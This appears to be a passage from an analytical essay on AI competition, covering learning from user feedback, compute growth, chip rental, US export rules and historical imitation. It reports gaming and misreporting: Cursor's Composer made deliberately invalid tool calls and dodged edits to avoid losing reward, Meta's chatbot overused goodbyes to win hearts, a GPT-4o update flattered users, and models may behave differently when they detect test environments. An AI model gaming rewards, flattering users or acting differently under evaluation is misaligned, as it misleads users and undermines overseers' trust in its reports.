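Its autocomplete model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards actions that earned a reward. In a simplified version, Tab earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

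0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so Tab gains by speaking up only when that chance is above 25 percent.

The new version of Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. This means fewer interruptions for programmers, but it doesn't show that Tab can do harder work.

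This method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A rival that obtained last year's logs could not use them in the same way. A developer with fewer users could use the same method but would wait longer for each batch of reactions.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, which writes larger pieces of code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. It reported these changes from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions:

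- Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often.
- Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.
- Composer responded with 10.3 percent less delay.

The quality improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't report how many cycles produced the improvements or what the same computing power would have achieved on simulated tasks.

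Composer also learned to avoid losing reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems.

Most users respond to Composer within an hour. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer reactions, though each will be to a finished result. Followers with few users may therefore find it harder to collect enough feedback as jobs get longer.

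A developer can also learn from use what its model should practise. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the company started with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that reflect the most common uses of Cursor. The team built its private benchmark from its own engineers' sessions. The median task in that benchmark changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two public benchmarks. A follower without any customers could build a similar test from its own engineers' work.

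The next version, Composer 2.5, used the same base and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it cost $0.44 per task, while Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14. So a company with many users and a borrowed base model came close to the leaders. But Cursor also had help from SpaceX, which planned to give it tens of thousands of chips for training Composer 2.5, according to a report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), so we can't tell from the ranking how much the data contributed.

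### Learning from chatbot users

Meta ran a larger live experiment with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users could mark an answer with a heart, and did so for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model, which predicts how people will react to an answer, on a million examples. About 100,000 of these had hearts. They then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on the predicted hearts, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

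| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another model, trained on the preferences of hired annotators. People often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so the chatbot started saying goodbye too often, sometimes in every message. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The training changed users' reactions mostly by making the chatbot more cheerful.

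The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many users a follower needs. At one heart per 1,000 messages, Meta needed about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. At the same rate, ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day would yield that many hearts in about 36 minutes. Kimi's 7.3 million users would take about two weeks if each sent an average of one message a day. The leader can collect the data faster, but a follower can collect the same amount unless the amount that is useful keeps growing.

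In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversations could replace paid annotators. They extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and used them to train reward models. The larger model scored 86.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 95.1 for the best model trained on annotators' choices. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, which measures whether style or length skews a reward model's judgments, it scored 69.7, compared with 62.8 for the best annotator-trained model. The reward models were built on different base models, so the data explains only part of these differences.

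Feedback from users needed cleaning. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent contained no explicit feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent positive. Some users complained because the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Correcting just 572 such labels raised the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising proper refusals from 28.5 to 90.4 percent, but the model became worse at recognising harmless requests. Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, a reward model did better when the data came from ten times as many people. A large and varied audience may therefore teach a developer more than a small group of heavy users.

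Learning from a stronger model can work better than learning from users. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared the two with small models, Vicuna and Mistral, and GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model. MT-Bench has 80 short, fairly easy questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones. Their results with WildChat data were:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
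|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Users' praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers, revised to address complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the stronger model's answers worked better than training on users' praise and complaints in all four columns of results. Revising those answers to address complaints improved results on the easy questions but worsened them on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess what users want but haven't said may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

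The study is better evidence against the value of old logs than against the value of Cursor's loop, because the users were reacting to answers from models other than the one being trained. Even the distillation used real people's requests, though only 20,000 of them.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

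OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were good. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

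More ratings would not have solved this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If people consistently prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, ratings from a billion users can mislead a developer in the same direction as ratings from a million.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not measure how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Changes to memory may also have contributed. Wide use did help OpenAI find the problem, since two days of monitoring after the release revealed what earlier tests had missed. A developer with many users can use their experience to find faults even when their ratings are a poor guide for training.

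### Diminishing returns in search

Search engines have learned from clicks for much longer than chatbots have learned from conversations. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much past search data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The overall difference in quality between the engines came from less popular searches.

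Sampling error helps explain why. Suppose that a search engine wants to know which of two results people prefer, and *n* users have chosen between them. The standard error of the measured share is at most 0.5 / √*n*. If a leader has ten times a follower's data, their errors might look like this:

| Search | Leader's choices and error | Follower's choices and error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000,000; 0.05 points | 100,000; 0.16 points |
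| Rare | 100; 5 points | 10; 16 points |

Both companies know what people want from the common search. For the rare one, the follower could easily rank the wrong result first.

But users may not respond much to the difference. Allcott and colleagues found in their experiment that Bing lost few users when its results got worse. They also concluded from Microsoft's search logs that giving Microsoft Google's data on searches and clicks might change market shares only modestly. So *g* seems to be well below 1 in search.

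A language model can apply what it learns from one request to another, so it may need fewer examples of each kind than a search engine does, and the returns from more data could fade sooner. But people ask models for much more varied work. If nearly every long job resembles a rare search, the returns could fade later than they do for search engines.

### What a follower can use instead

As a substitute for data from use, a follower can have its model practise in simulated environments. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Using so many agents requires a capable model and a lot of computing power, so this substitute favours a follower that lacks users but has chips.

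Simulations also leave things out. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues note that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and behave differently in it.

Even crude simulated users can help improve models on tasks with clear right answers. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and had simulated users point out the mistakes without correcting them. The locations of the mistakes came from human annotations. Training on revised solutions raised a small Llama model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

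Paid experts are most useful where users can't judge an answer. A patient may rate a reassuring but wrong diagnosis highly, while a doctor would spot the mistake. Experts cost more per judgment than users do, and a developer has to know which tasks to give them. Even a fairly small sample of real requests could help the developer choose those tasks.

Distillation can pass on some of what the leader learned from its users. If users' corrections taught Claude to write better code, a follower that trains on code Claude wrote gets part of the benefit without those users. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

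Epoch AI also describes several limits to distillation. Much smaller models can't learn to do everything a large one can, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than on other work. A leader can keep its best model private or block suspicious customers. The follower's model usually also has to learn from its own attempts to reason well, so the follower still needs practice environments.

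Learning from use is sometimes hard to separate from distillation. Cursor says that Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of programmers working with agents. Those records could include outputs from OpenAI's models, which is the distillation risk that IDC raised. Cursor doesn't say whether it removed rivals' outputs from Grok's training data. If it didn't, some of Grok's improvement may have come from imitating rivals' models.

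### Comparing domains with many and few users

If data from use gives a developer a lasting advantage, its lead should grow faster in domains where it has more users. The size of the lead at one moment proves little, because people choose models that are already good at their work. A useful test would follow several domains over time:

1. Estimate how much usable data each developer gets in each domain.
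2. Measure the gap between their models on private tests, and repeat the measurement a year later.
3. Check whether the gap widened most where the leader had the largest advantage in data.
4. Account for differences in spending on experts, simulated tasks and computing power.

The last step is difficult because developers tend to spend more where they have more customers.

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, is a rough example. The Decoder reported that the company lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding before it gained access to Cursor's data. Mills reported in July 2026 that, according to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but did not match rivals' largest, latest models. This is consistent with Cursor's data having helped, though SpaceXAI and Cursor also used the new simulated environments.

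Later scores give some evidence by domain. The first three columns of this table come from Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, so they are company-reported. The last shows how much the odds of success rose between the two Grok versions, treating each score as a success rate:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | Increase in Grok's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0, software | 40.4% | 46.3% | 51.8% | 1.3 times |
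| DeepSWE, software | 65.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long terminal jobs | 20.3% | 37.6% | 57.9% | 2.4 times |
| EEBench, electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 1.6 times |
| Harvey, legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 6.7% | 1.3 times |
| HealthBench Professional, medicine | 48.5% | 56.7% | 62.1% | 1.4 times |

Grok improved about as much in legal work as on the two software tests, and more in electrical engineering. Its largest gain was in long terminal jobs, which are close to programming, but Cursor had also trained it on tasks that take many hours. Grok clearly leads Fable in law and electrical engineering, and trails it on CursorBench. These scores are therefore weak evidence that data from Cursor's users gave Grok a special advantage in coding.

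They can't rule one out, either. Grok 4.7 has a larger base model, which could have improved it in every domain. Grok 4.5 may already have captured most of the benefit of Cursor's data, and lessons from coding may have helped with other work.

A developer could get a much clearer answer by training two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one on data from its users and the other on simulated tasks and experts' judgments. It would then compare the two copies in domains where it has many users and in domains where it has few.

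## Estimating how fast a follower could scale up

Gaps in chips, customers and data can close, some of them within months. A comparison of two developers therefore needs an estimate of how quickly the weaker one could grow.

Scholars of international relations distinguish a state's latent power, mainly the wealth and population it could turn into military strength, from its mobilized power, the armies and weapons it already has. A rich, populous state with a small army might lose a war this year but win the same war in five years if its enemies let it arm in the meantime.

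AI developers, and the companies and states behind them, have both kinds of power too:

| Resource | Latent | Mobilized |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips that pick advertisements or serve other companies | Chips that train and run the developer's own models |
| Electricity | Spare generating capacity | Power connected to a working data centre |
| Money | Profits from other businesses, and the ability to borrow | Signed leases and equipment already paid for |
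| Staff | Engineers in other jobs | A team that has trained a frontier model |
| Customers | People who use the company's other products | People who give the model work |

Latent resources can go unused for a long time, as China's electricity does while chips are short. A developer with chips on order may also have nowhere to run them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that empty land can't replace a site with permits and a large power connection.

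### Finding the slowest step

An estimate of how long a follower needs can proceed in four steps:

1. List what the follower lacks for the kind of power in question.
2. Estimate how long it would take to build or buy each item.
3. Look for shortcuts. The follower may be able to rent an item or redirect it from another part of its company, or its government may be able to commandeer it.
4. Add up the times of steps that have to follow one another. The longest chain of necessary steps sets the date.

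Some lead times are known from experience. Epoch AI reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A training run might take another three months. A follower also has to work out the leader's methods, which can be quick. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

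Suppose a follower needs three months to install rented chips, three to train a model on them and two for business customers to test it. It could compete for those customers after eight months. If its security vetting took as long as Anthropic's, it would have to wait 18 months to supply the Pentagon. Faster delivery of chips would let it compete for business customers sooner but wouldn't shorten the wait to supply the Pentagon.

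A developer can raise money well before its equipment arrives. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, $34.5 billion of it for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, but they release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and will have paid out only around $24 billion by summer 2027.

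Most followers would find it harder to borrow on these terms. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors charged 5.75 percent on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't back. On $24 billion, that difference would cost $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth somewhat less than this, because some of the extra interest compensates the unprotected lenders for being repaid last.

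### How long it takes to draw level

Suppose that a follower has a share *s* of the leader's compute, and that each year the follower's compute is multiplied by *F* and the leader's by *L*. The follower draws level after

ln(1/*s*) / ln(*F*/*L*) years.

The answer depends heavily on what the leader does:

| Follower's growth per year | Leader's growth per year | Years to draw level from a tenth | Years to draw level from a half |
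|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 4× | 2× | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 4× | None | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

In the first row, the leader's advantage in number of chips grows for years even though the ratio between the two is shrinking. If the leader starts with 1 million H100e and the follower with 100,000, the leader is 900,000 ahead. A year later it has 3 million against 400,000 and is 2.6 million ahead. The gap widens for about seven years, then shrinks to zero in less than one.

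The table assumes that both developers pay the same price for compute. A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader and pays twice the price starts with a twentieth of the compute. If its compute then grows 4× a year while the leader's grows 3×, it needs 10.4 years to catch up. The leaders' purchases can also raise prices for everyone. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30 percent that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

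No follower could quadruple its compute every year for eight years, since it would end up with about 65,000 times what it started with. In an Epoch AI example, the two largest developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI found that chip production is growing more slowly, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

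If a follower began with a tenth of the leader's compute and grew it 4× a year while the leader grew 3×, it would have 42 percent of the leader's compute after five years. If chip supply then held both to the same growth rate, it would stay at 42 percent. A follower that far behind can therefore catch up only if the leader slows down or if it obtains chips that someone else is using.

### Renting chips and redirecting them

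Anthropic is the clearest case of a follower in compute catching up. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure had roughly quadrupled each year, from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's had roughly tripled each year. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If compute grows as fast as spending, the formula implies that Anthropic would catch up about 16 months later, around April 2027.

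That date is very uncertain. Anthropic would need more than three years to catch up if OpenAI's compute was at the top of Epoch AI's range for it and Anthropic's was at the bottom of its own range, but Anthropic was already ahead if the reverse was true. The growth rates are also averages over several years, and either company's growth could speed up or slow down.

Renting has helped Anthropic grow this fast. The Information's headline *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates the scale, although such deals usually deliver chips over several years. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, holds about half as much compute as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. These rentals moved mobilized power from one developer to its rivals, though SpaceXAI could take it back when the contracts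 end. Meanwhile, SpaceXAI planned to expand its other main site, Colossus 2, to around 1.4 million H100e.

A follower that wants to rent chips has few companies to rent from. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google competes with many of the developers that might want its chips, and Meta uses most of its chips itself.

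Meta had the opposite problem from Anthropic. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and billions of people used its apps, but it lacked a competitive model. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Then Zuckerberg made frontier AI a priority, offered top researchers enormous pay and promised his new laboratory more compute than almost anyone else had. Meta's slowest step was building a team that could train a good model.

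Meta seems to have managed it. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company had begun distilling from Meta's and Google's latest models. This suggests that Meta's latest models are good, since few developers would bother to copy a poor one.

### The American rule on rented chips

Chinese developers have also grown by renting. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A US rule now restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Its main terms, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU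 Remote Access* (2026) and other law firms describe them, are these:

- Supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world requires a licence if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China, or to their subsidiaries.
- "Significant" means more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
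- The rule also applies if a data centre bought its chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

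The limit leaves a Chinese developer very little capacity. By the estimate given earlier, 750 standard H100s could hold only about 40 copies of Kimi K3's weights. Commercial recommendation systems are exempt, so a Chinese company could still rent chips abroad to recommend videos to its users. But the rule covers changes of use, so the company would probably need a licence to switch those chips to training a frontier model.

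It is unclear how well the rule will hold up. The Bureau had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the Bureau thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule in court could make the same argument. The Bureau may also grant licences.

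If China lost a quarter of its compute at once, and its compute then grew 4× a year while the leader's grew 3×, it would take one year to regain its previous position relative to the leader. Some developers would lose more than others because they rent far more compute abroad.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Moonshot is one of the developers most exposed to a loss of foreign compute. It rents computing power for training and prefers foreign suppliers, Reuters' source said. It has released a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It now expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, because the capacity available to it in China couldn't make up for the loss. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

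Moonshot has been looking for more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, according to the same report. Using computing power in Europe would not by itself avoid the rule, since the threshold applies there too. The report also cites The Information's account that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

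Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, before the end of the year. Its delay seems to have begun for another reason. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of it to American developers' better defences against distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, which it linked to Chinese developers. The new rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

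Reuters attributes all of this to unnamed sources, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai responded to its questions. Someone close to a Chinese developer might exaggerate the harm to discourage further restrictions, or blame Washington for a project that was late anyway. If the sources are right, Z.ai has already missed its schedule, whereas Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast of what would happen if the company lost all its foreign compute. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture.

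Both developers face defences against distillation and a shortage of chips, and each obstacle makes the other harder to get around. A developer that can't distil has to run more of its own experiments, which take chips, and one that is short of chips has more reason to distil. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, which suggests that good defences could set a follower back more than losing a quarter of its chips would.

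### Chinese chips and smuggled ones

Chinese factories are unlikely to replace the rented chips soon. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. If it fell from 4 percent to 1 percent in two years, it would halve each year, so if Nvidia's output grew 2.5 times a year, like the market as a whole, Huawei's would grow only 1.25 times.

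AI chips are of little use without high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. According to Epoch AI, this memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts together, limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the processors themselves did. In September 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek was planning a large order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, and that component shortages could delay the chips.

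Imports may help more than domestic production. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China on conditions that include independent testing in the United States and checks on the buyer's customers. But the US government can end such sales, as it did with an earlier chip.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Trade records offer some support. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how the two countries record trade could explain part of the gap.

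It is hard to tell from a finished model how its developer got the chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. Even if he is right, some of those chips may have been in foreign data centres. The new rule would cut off access to rented chips but would not stop developers from using smuggled chips already in China.

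### If a state pooled its companies' chips

Moonshot is short of compute partly because other companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, hold chips it could use. If the government could order them to hand over capacity, it might end the shortage within weeks. The AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024, in which a Chinese national project controls two-thirds of the country's compute, shows how much a state could gain this way.

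More recent figures make the pool look larger relative to OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI found from customs records and data on domestic production that about 10 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, or roughly 2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Two-thirds of that would be 1.3 million, about three-quarters of what OpenAI had. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Two-thirds of that would be less than 0.7 million, about two-fifths of OpenAI's total. Both comparisons overstate China's position, because they count chips that its companies have bought but may not have installed, while OpenAI's total covers only chips in use.

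A pool of Chinese chips would be better at running copies of an existing model than at training a new one. Copies can run in separate data centres, on different makes of chip, without communicating much. A large training run needs many chips that communicate constantly, and China's are scattered. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2. To pool the chips, the government would also have to slow or shut down services that hundreds of millions of people use, such as Doubao.

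Pooling increases a follower's compute once but doesn't make it grow faster afterwards. If a Chinese pool began with three-quarters of OpenAI's compute and doubled each year while OpenAI's tripled, it would have half as much as OpenAI after one year and a third as much after two. Slower growth is a realistic assumption, since Epoch AI found that the share of compute owned by Chinese companies had been falling.

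The United States could also pool chips. A fifth of the compute that the five largest American owners hold would be about 2.8 million H100e, more than all of China had. The US government might struggle to take it, since the companies would probably sue, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon pressured it. China's government may therefore be able to pool chips faster, though it would have far fewer of them.

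### Whether a short delay could be decisive

A six-month delay matters more if the leader is speeding up. Suppose a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. If compute triples every year, the follower always has 58 percent as much as the leader (1/√3). If growth instead rises from 3 times in the first year to 6 times in the second and 12 times in the third, the follower ends those years with 58, 41 and 29 percent of the leader's compute. The delay is six months throughout, so an analyst who measures the gap only in months would miss this decline.

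People who expect this point to AI research, where a leader can use more copies of a better model to design the next one. Epoch AI thinks these gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" in April 2026, but that this will probably change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap did not. Revenue growth has also sped up, which lets companies buy more chips. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew at an annual rate of 3.1 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 7.5 times in the first part of 2026.

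The supply of chips is not speeding up in the same way. Growth in the computing power of new chips has been steady since 2024, after a surge in 2023. OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its forecast implies growth of only about 2.5 times a year through 2027, if Epoch AI is right to read "low double-digit" gigawatts as 12. Better chips will add to that growth, as they did before. So any acceleration would have to come mostly from using chips better, and the experiments needed to find such improvements also require chips.

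At present, a six-month delay looks serious but recoverable. The leader triples its compute each year, so the delay reduces the follower's relative compute by a factor of 1.7. The follower could make that up in about two years by quadrupling its own compute each year. If AI research does begin to accelerate, a follower would have to speed up too to keep the same share of the leader's power. An early sign of this acceleration would be that a follower stays about six months behind while the gap in scores on hard private tests grows with each release.

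## Testing the idea against historical cases

AI companies have been competing over general-purpose models for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell whether a follower that matches the leader's technology usually goes on to match its power. Older technologies have longer records, which economists and political scientists have used to work out what a follower needs besides the technology.

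### Why imitators can earn more than inventors

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece asks why inventors often earn less from their inventions than the companies that copy them. He argues that who profits depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things an innovator needs to profit from it, such as factories, distribution and repair staff.

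Patents and trade secrets protect a few inventions well, but rivals can get around many patents at modest cost. What engineers write down also leaks more easily than tacit knowledge, the skills people pass on by demonstration.

Complementary assets differ in how closely they are tied to the invention. A company can make running shoes mostly with ordinary equipment, which Teece calls a generic asset, and an innovator can usually rent such assets on good terms. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, and those shops were of little use without the engine. If an invention is easy to copy and one company controls a specialised asset that everyone needs, that company could in principle take all the profit.

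Complementary assets matter less while companies are still competing over a product's basic design. Once a dominant design emerges, price and volume matter more. Teece adds that as a gap in technology closes, competition shifts to complementary assets. In the 1980s Gordon Moore of Intel said it was hard to tell which of the ten leading chip companies was ahead, and that Intel had to stay close to the Japanese in manufacturing. If AI follows this pattern, benchmark parity will make differences in compute and distribution matter more.

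IBM's personal computer of 1981 shows that complementary assets can make an ordinary product successful. Its architecture was unremarkable and its parts were mostly standard, but IBM's name attracted shops and software writers. IBM estimated that about 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it by mid-1983. The open design that helped attract these products also let other manufacturers build compatible machines, and IBM lost its dominance.

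### What armies have to change, and what they can copy

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs money to buy or build it, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. In his dissertation on the same subject, he writes that a state lacking either can look for a way to counter the innovation, form an alliance or move towards neutrality. He argues that these requirements affect how fast an innovation spreads and also "drive its effect on international politics" (quoted in the Strategic Studies Quarterly review). An innovation that is cheap and fits existing routines should therefore give its inventor only a short advantage.

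Money is easier to measure than an organisation's ability to change. When Horowitz studied the spread of suicide bombing, he measured terrorist groups' flexibility by their age, on the theory that older groups resist change. In an exchange published by H-Diplo | ISSF, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli replied that a group's size would be a better measure. Analysts need to settle on a measure before they look at who adopted an innovation, because otherwise they can explain every failure by calling the organisation rigid.

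Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitating the best weapons has become far more difficult since the late nineteenth century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components might interfere with each other, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of components. An aircraft with 500 components has about 125,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion, though most pairs never affect each other.

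An imitator therefore needs laboratories, test facilities and experienced workers before it can use stolen designs. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The article mainly compares Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 fighter. Mauro Gilli said in an interview in Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

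The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the Gillis pay too little attention to the arms trade, which can spread technology that imitators could not build. The propeller story supports this objection, because in the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought precision milling machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

China's military has also improved since 2019. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion article, argues that a brief air battle in which Indian fighters faced Chinese-made missiles revealed the capabilities needed to dominate future air combat. One battle is weak evidence, and Andrea Gilli had allowed that some countries might catch up with time and effort. But a theory that predicts only slow progress is hard to refute unless it includes a timescale.

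### Spreading a technology through an economy

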